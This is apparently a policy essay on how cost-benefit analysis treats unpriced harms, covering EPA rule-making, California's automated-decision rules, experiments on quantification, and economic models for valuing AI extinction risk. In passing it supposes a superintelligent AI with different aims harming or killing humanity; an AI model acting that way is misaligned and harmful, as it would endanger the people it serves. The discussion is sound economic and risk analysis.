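In January 2026, the EPA announced in its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines that it would no longer put a dollar value on reductions in fine particles and ozone (EPA, 2026). It said its past estimates had given the public a "false sense of precision", especially when it applied one national average value to every ton of pollution, wherever people lived. It said it would resume pricing these effects once it had enough confidence in its models.

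The agency's complaint about national averages is reasonable, because a ton of pollution does more harm upwind of a city than in a desert. But Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) point out in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the EPA had long published ranges and probabilities alongside its best estimates, and that scientific panels had repeatedly reviewed and supported its methods. They also object that the agency kept its uncertain costs in dollars while dropping its uncertain benefits. Hubbell used to lead the EPA team that produced the benefit estimates, so he is partly defending his own work, but the turbine analysis clearly shows the difference in treatment.

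The EPA estimated that the rule would save companies between $34 million and $87 million in total, at a 3% discount rate. The savings come from efficient turbines that burn less fuel. The rule allows these turbines to emit more nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles. The agency counted the fuel savings over each turbine's 30-year life but counted the extra pollution only up to 2032. It reported that pollution in tons and described the diseases it can cause, but did not estimate how many people would fall ill or die.

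It is unclear whether the missing health figure would have changed the outcome. *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the EPA's 2024 analysis of an earlier, stricter proposal put the health benefits at $27–92 million a year. The final rule is weaker, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* explains, and would cut emissions by at most 296 tons in 2032, so its health benefits would also be much smaller. Arnold & Porter add that the law requires the EPA to base such standards on the best available technology, taking its cost into account, rather than on a comparison of costs with health benefits.

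An EPA spokeswoman told The New York Times that not monetising a health effect "does not equal not considering" it (*E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution*, 2026). The newspaper reported that the change would apply to every proposal from the agency's air office. Jeff Holmstead, who ran that office under George W. Bush, told GBH (2026) that the law lets the EPA assess health benefits without pricing them, as it already does for some toxic pollutants. But he thought a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis had to try to price both the costs and the benefits.

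The EPA made a much larger decision on 14 September 2026, when it repealed most of its 2024 limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. In its fact sheet, the EPA put the savings at up to $310 billion. Two months later, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, which Hubbell co-wrote, estimated that the repeal would also cause health losses worth more than twice the savings the EPA claimed, because power plants that burn more coal and gas emit more particles. Adding the repeal of greenhouse gas limits for cars brings the health losses to about $780 billion.

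Those figures come from a model of the electricity and car markets up to 2050, and they depend on forecasts such as how much power data centres will need. Even if the true loss were half the estimate, it would roughly equal the savings. The administration had long opposed the limits and argued that they relied on technology that was not ready, so we can't conclude that the EPA repealed them because nobody had priced the health effects. But the missing price did change the public comparison, since people who read only the fact sheet saw a saving of $310 billion and no figure to compare it with.

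Removing a price can reverse the conclusion of an analysis without any new evidence about the harm. According to Sinden, when the first Trump administration reviewed a rule protecting wetlands, it moved benefits that the Obama administration had priced into the unquantifiable category. This cut the total benefits by 85–90%, from above the costs to below them.

### California's rules on automated decisions

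The California Privacy Protection Agency faced the same difficulty with AI. In November 2024 it formally proposed rules for businesses that use automated systems to make important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. These businesses would have to tell people about the system beforehand, explain on request how it reached a decision and, in many cases, let them opt out. The proposal would also require some businesses to assess privacy risks and have their cybersecurity audited.

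State law requires an economic assessment of any rule this expensive. The agency's assessment covered the whole package:

| Effect | How the agency expressed it |
|---|---|
| Businesses' compliance costs in the first year | $3.5 billion |
| Cybercrime losses avoided in 2027 | $1.5 billion |
| Cybercrime losses avoided in 2036 | $66.3 billion |
| People's knowledge of how businesses use their data, and control over it | In words |
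| Less discrimination and fewer unfair automated decisions | In words |

The only large benefit with a dollar value came from preventing cybercrime, which depends mostly on the audits. The safeguards against automated decisions had a dollar cost, but their main benefits, such as fairness and control, were described only in words.

The package as a whole still showed large net benefits despite the missing figures. Its total may have been too high, since the $66.3 billion benefit for 2036 is four times the losses that cybercrime victims reported to the FBI in 2024. Even allowing for unreported losses, a benefit of that size requires bold assumptions about how fast cybercrime will grow and how much of it an audit can prevent. The automated-decision rules looked much worse when considered separately, because they had a cost but no priced benefit of their own.

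The agency then narrowed those rules considerably:

| | Proposal, November 2024 | Final rules, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that replace human decisions or are a key factor in them | Those that replace human decisions or substantially do so |
| Decisions covered | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Jobs, pay, lending, housing, education and health care |
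| Profiling for targeted advertising | Covered | Dropped |
| Profiling of workers, students and people in public places | Covered | Dropped from these rules |

CalMatters, a news organisation that covers California politics, reported in 2025 that the agency's staff expected the changes to cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million. About 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. The expected saving was $691 million, but the loss to people who would no longer get an explanation or a chance to opt out had no price. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

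The record doesn't establish that the unpriced benefits lost because they were unpriced. CalMatters reported pressure from business groups, state legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom, who argued that the rules would be expensive, might hold back innovation and took over decisions that belonged to the legislature. The argument about the legislature's authority would have been just as strong if the agency had put a large dollar value on fairness. The case does show that an official assessment can price one side of a trade-off in AI policy and not the other.

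### Experiments on numbers and words

Experiments can separate the effect of a number from other influences on a decision. *Does Counting Change What Counts?* (Chang, Kirgios, Mullainathan and Milkman, 2024) reports 21 experiments in which more than 23,000 participants made choices involving trade-offs in management, public policy and shopping.

In one type of choice, a manager compares two employees, one more likely to earn a promotion and the other more likely to stay with the company. Some participants saw the chances of promotion as numbers and the chances of staying in another form, such as a verbal estimate or a chart. Others saw the reverse. The employees were the same in both versions, so if the format had no effect, the two groups should have made the same choices on average.

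Participants shifted towards whichever employee was better on the quality expressed in numbers. Chang and her colleagues call this quantification fixation. It also appeared when money was at stake, in hiring tasks that paid participants for good choices and in decisions about donations to charity.

The participants may have been sensible to give a word like "likely" less weight than an exact percentage, since it could mean 60% or 90%. This could explain some of the results with verbal estimates, but it is a weaker explanation for the charts, which can show a quantity almost as precisely as a number.

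The researchers think people give numbers more weight mainly because numbers are easier to compare. It is easy to see that 80 is more than 65, but harder to decide how much better "very likely" is than "likely". The preference for numbers was indeed weaker when they were harder to compare. Presenting effects that lack numbers in a form people can compare at a glance may therefore reduce that preference.

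The effect favours whichever side has numbers, so it can favour safeguards as well as industry. If an agency gave a safeguard's benefits in dollars but described its costs only as "moderate", the same habit would make people too keen to regulate.

### Do trained analysts make the same mistake?

Most of the participants were ordinary members of the public making quick choices. Officials spend months writing a rule, have instructions to consider unpriced effects and must answer public comments about them, so they should be less likely to ignore those effects. But analysts spend their days comparing numbers, and the people they advise may read only a summary table. No experiment of this kind has tested whether regulators writing a real rule behave like the participants, so the evidence about regulators is indirect.

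Some of the evidence comes from officials on opposite sides of the dispute. Lisa Heinzerling, a critic of cost-benefit analysis who worked at the EPA under Barack Obama, recalled that White House review made the agency's staff "deeply wary" of rules whose costs were high compared with their priced benefits. Cass Sunstein, a defender of the method who ran the White House office that did those reviews, wrote that an agency is unlikely to go ahead with a rule if its priced costs exceed its priced benefits. Their agreement makes the observation more credible, though not every rule that agencies abandoned for this reason would have been worth having.

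Researchers can lose sight of unpriced effects too. Sinden cites an article in which Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock acknowledged that effects without a price might tip the balance in particular cases. Later in the article, they reviewed 95 major rules and concluded that 14 would probably fail a cost-benefit test. OMB has done something similar in its reports to Congress. In 2014 it put the net benefits of federal rules in Obama's first term at $200 billion a year, and explained several pages later that the figure was incomplete. Even when analysts know that something is missing, their warning gets lost as other people repeat the total.

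However, agencies have adopted rules that the priced effects alone did not clearly justify. All 45 rules in Sinden's sample were final, including the 15 whose priced benefits fell short of their costs or might have. Her sample can't show how many rules agencies dropped earlier, because it includes only final rules.

The best-documented exception is a US rule requiring cameras that show drivers what is behind their car. Rowell's *Partial Valuation in Cost–Benefit Analysis* describes the road safety agency's 2010 analysis of the rule. Reversing vehicles killed 292 people a year, and 44% of them were children under five, many hit by a parent. The agency estimated that requiring cameras would save 95–112 lives a year and cost $1.9–2.7 billion. That came to at least $11.8 million per life saved, but the agency valued a life at $6.1 million. It argued that these figures were incomplete because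 they left out factors such as how young the victims were. It adopted the rule in 2014, although the priced costs still exceeded the priced benefits.

Unpriced harm can therefore decide a case, at least when, as here, the harm is as vivid as a parent running over a child and Congress has told the agency to act. Most intangible harms from AI, such as never learning why an automated system rejected your job application, are less vivid, and Congress has not told an agency to act on them.

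### Does pricing a harm distort it?

Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling made the best-known case against pricing in *Priceless* (2004). They argue that life, health and nature are not goods for sale, and that pricing them changes the question from what a company may do to others, which people judge as citizens, to what they would pay as consumers to avoid a small risk. They also argue that a dollar total looks complete when it isn't, so readers forget whatever has no price.

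Their argument about totals has good support from the experiments and Sinden's study. The mercury rule provides another example. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court's majority compared the rule's cost of $9.6 billion a year with the $4–6 million in benefits that the EPA had been able to attribute directly to cutting toxic pollution. That figure covered only a small part of the harm from mercury, but it was the one everyone could quote. The Court ruled that the EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate, not that the benefits were too small.

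The broader claim, that pricing weakens protection, is harder to defend. In 2005 Ackerman, Heinzerling and Rachel Massey tried to support it with three successful policies, including the removal of lead from American petrol. They concluded that each would probably have failed a cost-benefit analysis carried out at the time. But in 1985 the EPA used a cost-benefit analysis to justify a much tighter limit on lead in petrol. Hubbell and Krupnick report that the EPA also defended a stricter standard for fine particles in 2024 by announcing that each dollar spent could bring up to $77 in health benefits. If a price necessarily weakened the case for protection, opponents of regulation would have had little reason to stop the EPA from publishing one.

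Sunstein disagrees. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), he accepts that agencies sometimes lack the information to price a benefit, but he wants them to use whatever they do know, such as a plausible range. He and other defenders of pricing warn that an effect with no figure is often treated as worth nothing. Rowell argues that if an agency says nobody can express an effect in money, it implies that people would pay nothing to secure it, which is plainly false of parents and the safety of their children.

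This is correct as arithmetic but too strong as a description of how decisions are made, since the camera rule passed because of benefits that added zero to the total. Officials can also refuse to price something because they consider it more important than money, so their refusal doesn't imply that it is worthless.

Abandoning cost-benefit analysis would not guarantee unpriced harms more attention. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) describes how the first Trump administration gave each agency a budget for the costs its rules could impose and told it to eliminate two rules for every new one. Neither requirement depended on a rule's benefits, priced or unpriced.

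### Moral objections and dignity

In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2017), Eric Posner and Sunstein extend the case for pricing to moral beliefs. Many people care about harm to strangers, future generations or animals, and feel worse off when a company or government causes it. Posner and Sunstein argue that this loss is real and may be large, and that agencies should measure it by what people would pay to prevent the harm. They do not claim that this loss is the main reason to protect the victims.

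Suppose 50 million people who don't use the imaginary chatbot would each pay $1 to stop its owner from reading teenagers' private conversations. That would add $50 million to the account, more than the $30 million for the users' own loss of privacy and autonomy.

The addition could easily be too large. The $1 would have to come from surveys, and people may name that sum for almost any good cause. Some of the 50 million may also care about the teenagers' overall welfare rather than their privacy specifically. Those people should object to a safeguard that makes the chatbot less useful to the teenagers, so an analyst who priced only their concern about privacy would overstate the harm. Even with better surveys, some people would pay to have a group they dislike treated worse, and an agency that counts moral feelings needs a reason to leave theirs out.

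Dignity is the hardest case. Obama's 2011 order on regulation allows agencies to consider human dignity and discuss it in words, but doesn't define the term. *Dignity as a Value in Agency Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Rachel Bayefsky, 2014) argues against measuring dignity by what people would pay for it, because dignity rests on people's equal worth, while what they can pay depends on their wealth. Bayefsky recommends that agencies instead describe precisely what is at stake for the people affected, an approach she calls qualitative specificity.

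Suppose an automated system rejects two job applicants without giving a reason. One has little money and would pay $5 for an explanation from a person, and the other would pay $500. Few people would say the second applicant suffered a hundred times the indignity. Agencies could avoid this part of the problem by using one average value for an explanation, just as they already use the same average value of a statistical life for rich and poor.

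Bayefsky's deeper objection is that a business may owe applicants an explanation regardless of what they would pay for it. An average would not answer that objection, but Rowell's idea of partial valuation answers some of it. A price can express only part of what something is worth. Parents who pay $200 for a car camera, for example, have not valued their child at $200. So an average of $50 per explanation would be a better entry than zero, provided nobody mistook it for the whole value. The $4–6 million figure for mercury suggests that people would often make that mistake.

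Bayefsky's approach carries the opposite risk, since people in Chang and colleagues' experiments tended to give less weight to descriptions in words than to numbers. But a precise description can include numbers that are not prices. When California's privacy agency narrowed its rules, for example, it could have estimated how many people a year would lose the right to an explanation, and printed that number beside the $691 million that businesses would save.

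## Does cost-benefit analysis undervalue catastrophe?

An agency could price a catastrophe by multiplying its probability, the number of deaths and the value of a statistical life (VSL). Some economists and philosophers have done this and concluded that governments should spend far more on preventing disasters. Others doubt that the result means much when millions could die and nobody knows the probability.

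### Pricing a 1% risk of death

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies ordinary American cost-benefit figures to a disaster in which AI kills everyone. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person (1% × $10 million), which is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. For 330 million Americans the total is $33 trillion, counting only people alive today.

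Jones, an economist at Stanford, spreads the $100,000 over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive, which gives roughly 5–10% of income a year. That is the value of removing the whole risk, so the right amount to spend also depends on how much of the risk the money would remove.

Societies sometimes make sacrifices on this scale. The United States gave up almost 4% of a year's output responding to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, although Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) also uses the VSL and estimates that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption.

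### How much to spend on safety

In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. If they spend x years' worth of GDP on safety, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = δ₀(1 − φ) + δ₀φe^(−ax)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money could remove, and a determines how fast the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, it arrives after ten years, and money could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. People keep spending until another dollar on safety is worth no more to them than a dollar of consumption.

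| Assumptions | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2% and most of the other assumptions over wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third. Even 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones.

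The best amount falls to zero when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. As an approximation, Jones gives the condition

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. W is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, W would be a tenth as large, the product would be 0.3, and people should spend nothing.

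But these percentages appear to be much too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, and in the model it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That is about $40 million for each death avoided, four times the VSL that Jones started with. The March 2025 draft seems to mix units. The model treats ten years' income as one unit but sets the value of a life at 180 units, although $10 million is 180 times one year's consumption. Measuring both in single years removes T from the condition, which leaves 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best amount to spend in the baseline case would be zero.

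The $100,000 figure does not depend on the model and still stands, but whether to spend anything depends on what the money would achieve. Under the exact version of the corrected condition, some spending is worthwhile if a year's GDP could remove more than about 80% of the removable risk. This threshold may be less demanding than it sounds, because a year's US GDP is more than $30 trillion, and the first few billion dollars spent on a neglected problem could achieve far more per dollar than the last few. Nobody has measured how much safety the money would buy, so Jones had to assume it.

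### A package of safeguards with a price

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, assess whether particular safeguards are worth their cost. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risks over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Combining these estimates gives a 17% chance of a catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

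Their package includes vaccine research, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death: 5/9 × 0.1 points | 0.055 points |
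| Expected American lives saved, out of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million each | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |

The benefits exceed the costs even though Shulman and Thornley chose a low VSL, a high discount rate and the latest possible date for the benefits. About 80% of the gain goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate as well, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

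The weak point is the estimated reduction of 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many versions of the coming decade, consistent with what we know now, and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. No experiment can check that judgment. Jones's baseline implies that spending this much, about 1.3% of a year's US GDP, would reduce each person's risk by less than 0.005 points. Shulman and Thornley's corresponding figure is about 12 times as large. The two calculations cover different threats, so they needn't agree, but either could be wrong by a factor of ten without anybody noticing.

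The case is better for pandemics than for AI. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, so analysts have some record to work from. Shulman and Thornley describe the AI risk estimates as the most speculative of the three. AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion of the package.

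### Can the value of one life be multiplied by millions?

Wolff explains that the VSL reflects ordinary consumer decisions about small risks, such as whether to buy a smoke alarm. A 1% risk of death is a thousand times larger than the 1-in-100,000 risk in the EPA's example, and people can't keep paying in proportion. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid the small risk doesn't have $10 million to avoid certain death, but would probably refuse any sum to accept it. Scaling up the VSL can therefore overstate what people would pay to avoid a large risk and understate what they would demand to bear it.

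Multiplying the VSL by the number of deaths also leaves out what survivors would lose if hospitals, courts and food supplies collapsed. An analyst can add some of those losses separately, but no standard price exists for the end of a society.

It is less clear whether deaths should count for more when they happen together. Suppose one danger is certain to kill 1,000 people in separate accidents, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million at once. The expected number of deaths is the same. A person who would rather face the separate accidents is averse to catastrophe, and an analysis that ignored this preference would undervalue large disasters. But in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies of attitudes to such risks and found more evidence against this aversion than for it.

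Extinction may be a special case. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences. An analyst would therefore be pricing opinions that change with a short prompt.

*The value of a statistical life is not a good metric*, a forum post, raises another objection to using the VSL for threats to humanity, which is that governments don't apply it consistently. Shulman and Thornley show how much the choice of value matters. Health researchers often judge treatments by their cost per year of healthy life. If each year is valued at $100,000, the benefits of the package would be about $412 billion, barely more than its cost. At $50,000, a common threshold that Shulman and Thornley consider outdated, the benefits would be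 half that, and the package would have to reduce the risk by more than 0.1 points to justify its cost.

### People who are not yet born

A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing, but Jones gives them no value in his baseline. When he adds one future generation the size of today's population, with each life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, the optimal level of spending almost doubles, from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. The unit problem makes both figures unreliable, but the addition triples the value at stake in any version of the model.

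Discounting further reduces the weight given to distant losses. At 3% a year, a death in 100 years counts for about a nineteenth as much as a death today, and at 7% for less than one eight-hundredth. Longtermists, whose main concern is humanity's long-term future, therefore think ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives far too little weight to extinction.

Shulman and Thornley reply that a common longtermist argument would justify too much sacrifice. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future people never to exist, a government should impose almost any burden on living people to make extinction slightly less likely. It might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, but voters would soon remove that government. Shulman and Thornley would instead count what living citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If each American would pay $5 a year, the government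 could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild after a disaster.

This approach counts future people only as far as living people care about them. Anyone who thinks unborn people matter in their own right will see it as a systematic undercount that better data can't correct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the standard formula, probability times loss, doesn't supply an agreed value for humanity's future. People have to settle that value on moral grounds before an analyst can enter a number.

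In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that the risk of extinction makes people more impatient. They care less about the future, so a greater threat reduces their incentive to prevent it. If humanity had a 1% chance of dying out every year, there would be only a 61% chance that anyone would be alive to receive a benefit due in 50 years. This may help explain why societies neglect such risks, but it is a weak justification for neglecting them, because a safeguard that made extinction less likely would also give people less reason to be impatient.

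### The dismal theorem

All these calculations assume that the expected loss is finite. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that it may not be. His "dismal theorem" combines a common assumption about poverty with a problem in statistics.

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. A standard formula makes its value proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption as a share of today's level and η is often about 2. With η = 2, an extra dollar would be worth 4 times as much as today if consumption fell by half, and 10,000 times as much if it fell to 1% of today's level. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit.

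Nobody knows exactly how likely extreme events are. Suppose consumption growth follows a bell curve, which makes enormous falls extremely unlikely. Analysts have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations. When they allow for the chance that it is wider than estimated, the bell curve becomes a Student-t distribution, whose "fat" tails make enormous falls more likely.

If y is the logarithm of consumption, the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is

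E = ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

where f(y) is the probability density of each outcome. As y falls towards minus infinity, the value of a dollar, e^(−ηy), grows exponentially. With a fat tail, f(y) shrinks only like a power of |y|, which is much slower. The product keeps growing, so the total is infinite. Adding more observations makes the tail thinner but never thin enough to change this.

Taken literally, the result implies that society should give up almost everything today to secure a little more consumption in the worst possible future. Weitzman didn't recommend that, and instead set a minimum level of consumption based on a number that works like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. With η at 2, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption if survival is worth 100 times annual consumption, and about 0.1% if it is worth 1,000 times.

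The expected value is now finite, but it depends heavily on that choice. An extra dollar is worth a million times as much as today at the lower minimum, and 10,000 times as much at the higher one. A tenfold change in the value of civilisation, which nobody knows even roughly, therefore changes the weight of the worst case a hundredfold. By the theorem, the expected value of a dollar rises without limit as the value of civilisation rises.

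### What the theorem needs

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, accepted the mathematics of the dismal theorem, but *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009) concludes that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) sets out those conditions.

The theorem holds only if the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, which Nordhaus finds unrealistic. Under the standard formula, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰, or any smaller number above zero. He thinks it more sensible to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, much as the VSL does for a single death.

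An infinite result also requires a fat enough tail. If the probability density near zero consumption is roughly proportional to c^k, the expected value of a dollar is finite as long as η < 1 + k. To estimate k, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He concluded that k could plausibly be about 3, so η would have to be at least 4 for the result to be infinite. Economists normally find lower values of η. But the most extreme falls suggested a fatter tail, and there were few of them. The evidence is therefore weakest for the events that matter most, and it includes no global catastrophe.

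Evidence from outside the statistical model can also limit the tail. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core records to estimate that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by no more than about 12°C. He also points out that the theorem does not account for policy. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, the damage they would do, however great, should not affect how much we spend on stopping asteroids.

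In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) agreed that an analyst can easily remove the infinity by capping the losses or cutting off the tail, but argued that the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the limit. He still wanted economists to do cost-benefit analyses of climate change, but to try many assumptions about extreme outcomes and tell policymakers when the results change with them.

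For AI, Nordhaus's criticism rules out an infinite expected loss but does not resolve Weitzman's practical worry. If an analyst values each of the world's 8 billion people at $10 million, the maximum loss from deaths is $80 quadrillion. But AI has no equivalent of the ice cores, so the analyst cannot use past data to estimate how quickly the probabilities shrink as losses approach that maximum.

### Guessed probabilities

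A finite loss can still be large enough to outweigh everything else in an account. Suppose someone guesses that the imaginary chatbot, which brings $60 million in benefits, has a one-in-a-billion chance each year of leading to the death of everyone on Earth. The expected cost is $80 quadrillion ÷ 1 billion = $80 million, so this guess alone would make the chatbot fail a cost-benefit test. At one in a trillion, which no evidence could distinguish from one in a billion, the cost would be $80,000 and hardly worth including.

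Weitzman warned against rounding small and uncertain probabilities down to zero, but he didn't treat them all alike. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroids' orbits and how often large ones have hit the Earth. He put the chance of a large asteroid strike over two centuries at about a ten-thousandth of his rough figure for a climate cataclysm. A small probability deserves more weight in an account if it comes from a record or a known mechanism than if someone made it up.

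The 1% risks used by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley are also judgements, though they are not tiny. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk to humanity was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, find no scientific consensus on the probability, but argue that international law obliges states to act anyway.

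The models may also overstate the harm by assuming too much about what would follow a failure. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that Jones and others assume that an AI far more capable than people, and with different aims, would harm them. Such a system might instead have reasons to help people, which would lower the risk.

### Cheaper ways to save lives

Even if a safeguard passes a cost-benefit test, the same money might save more lives elsewhere. Some health charities in poor countries can save a life for around $5,000, which is one two-thousandth of a $10 million VSL. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $2.2 million for each expected American life saved. If lives worldwide are counted, cutting the chance of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives on average, at $80,000 each. At their preferred figure of 0.5 points,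 the cost is $16,000 per life.

The charities still look cheaper, although they couldn't spend $400 billion and keep saving a life for every $5,000. For a US agency, the realistic alternatives to wastewater monitoring are other American safety rules rather than malaria nets abroad, and those rules often cost millions of dollars per life saved. The objection does show that a VSL of $10 million is an easy test, because many policies can pass it without being the best use of the money. It doesn't show that analysts have priced catastrophe wrongly.

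### The method, its inputs or neglect

The imaginary chatbot has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a failure costing $50 billion. Its other harms come to $52 million.

| Annual chance of the failure | Expected cost of the failure | Total harm | Does the chatbot pass, with $60 million in benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | $57 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | $102 million | No |
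| 1 in 100 | $500 million | $552 million | No |

The value assigned to a life affects the expected cost much less than the probability does. Suppose the $50 billion represents 5,000 deaths at $10 million each. Valuing each life at $5 million or $15 million, the ends of the range in Jones's simulations, would change the expected cost of the failure to $25 million or $75 million. That is a threefold difference, while the highest and lowest probabilities in the table differ by a factor of 100.

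For people alive today, the method has no strong built-in tendency to undervalue catastrophe. It values removing a 1% risk of death at more than a year's income per person. It can even be too permissive, because large benefits can offset the danger. In earlier work, Jones found that if AI also reduced ordinary mortality, relatively large risks of killing everyone could be worth taking. However, the method gives little weight to future generations and to the loss of a society as a whole, which is a real undercount for anyone who thinks they matter greatly.

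Cost-benefit analysis can undervalue or overvalue catastrophe depending on its inputs, since short historical records usually make the expected loss too low and alarming guesses can make it far too high.

An analysis that leaves out a catastrophe counts its harm as zero, so neglect can only lead to undercounting. Shulman and Thornley estimated that the world was spending less than $100 million a year to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. They suggest that people find such disasters hard to imagine, and that campaigners bear the burden of prevention while everyone shares the benefits, so politicians gain little by acting. AI companies also have reasons not to act. Jones told Gilson that each company may keep racing because slowing down alone would not stop the others.

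Low spending could be right if spending more would achieve nothing, so it doesn't prove that catastrophe is undervalued. But a government can't know whether spending more would help if it has never done the calculation.

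## How can a decision take account of harms that cannot be priced?

Break-even analysis, which OMB recommends for important unpriced effects, calculates how large the harm prevented by a safeguard would have to be to justify the safeguard's cost. It is often easier to judge whether a loss of privacy does at least $5 of harm than to put an exact price on it. Other methods set no explicit price, although some of them imply one.

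### A safeguard for the chatbot

Suppose the owner of the imaginary chatbot can buy a safeguard that costs $40 million a year and halves every harm.

| Harms counted | Total harm | Saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded money losses and deaths | $22 million | $11 million | −$29 million |
| All harms | $102 million | $51 million | +$11 million |

The safeguard fails if the analyst counts only the visible harms and passes if the analyst counts all of them. The break-even point lies in between. If the safeguard costs C and removes a share r of all harm, and the visible harms come to V, it is worth buying when the uncounted harms are at least

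U = C/r − V

Here that is $40 million ÷ 0.5 − $22 million = $58 million, or $5.80 per user. The owner now needs to know only whether the uncounted harms come to at least $58 million, not that they come to $80 million.

The $5.80 has to cover both lost privacy and the chance of the $50 billion failure. For each possible value of the lost privacy, an analyst can work out how likely the failure would have to be for the two to total $5.80.

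| Privacy loss per user | Annual chance of failure needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $0 | 1 in 860 |
| $1 | 1 in 1,040 |
| $3 | 1 in 1,790 |
| $5 | 1 in 6,250 |
| $5.80 | None |

Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 would therefore buy the safeguard even if they valued privacy at the $1 that users in the imaginary survey would pay for it.

The result also depends on how much harm the safeguard prevents. If it removed only 30%, the uncounted harms would have to reach $111 million to justify it, and it would not be worth its cost even on the full account. Safeguards can have unpriced costs too. If this one made the chatbot refuse some useful medical questions, costing each user $1, its true cost would be $50 million and the break-even point would rise to $7.80 per user. An analyst who applied the method only to harms would favour the safeguard too much.

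Passing the test doesn't make the chatbot worth running. With $60 million in benefits and all harms counted, it loses $42 million a year without the safeguard and $31 million with it, whereas withdrawing it would lose nothing. Buying the safeguard is never the best choice with these numbers. The chatbot is worth running without the safeguard if the uncounted harms are below $38 million, and withdrawing it is better if they are higher. The test is still useful to a regulator who can require a safeguard but can't withdraw the product.

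### Break-even studies of AI risk

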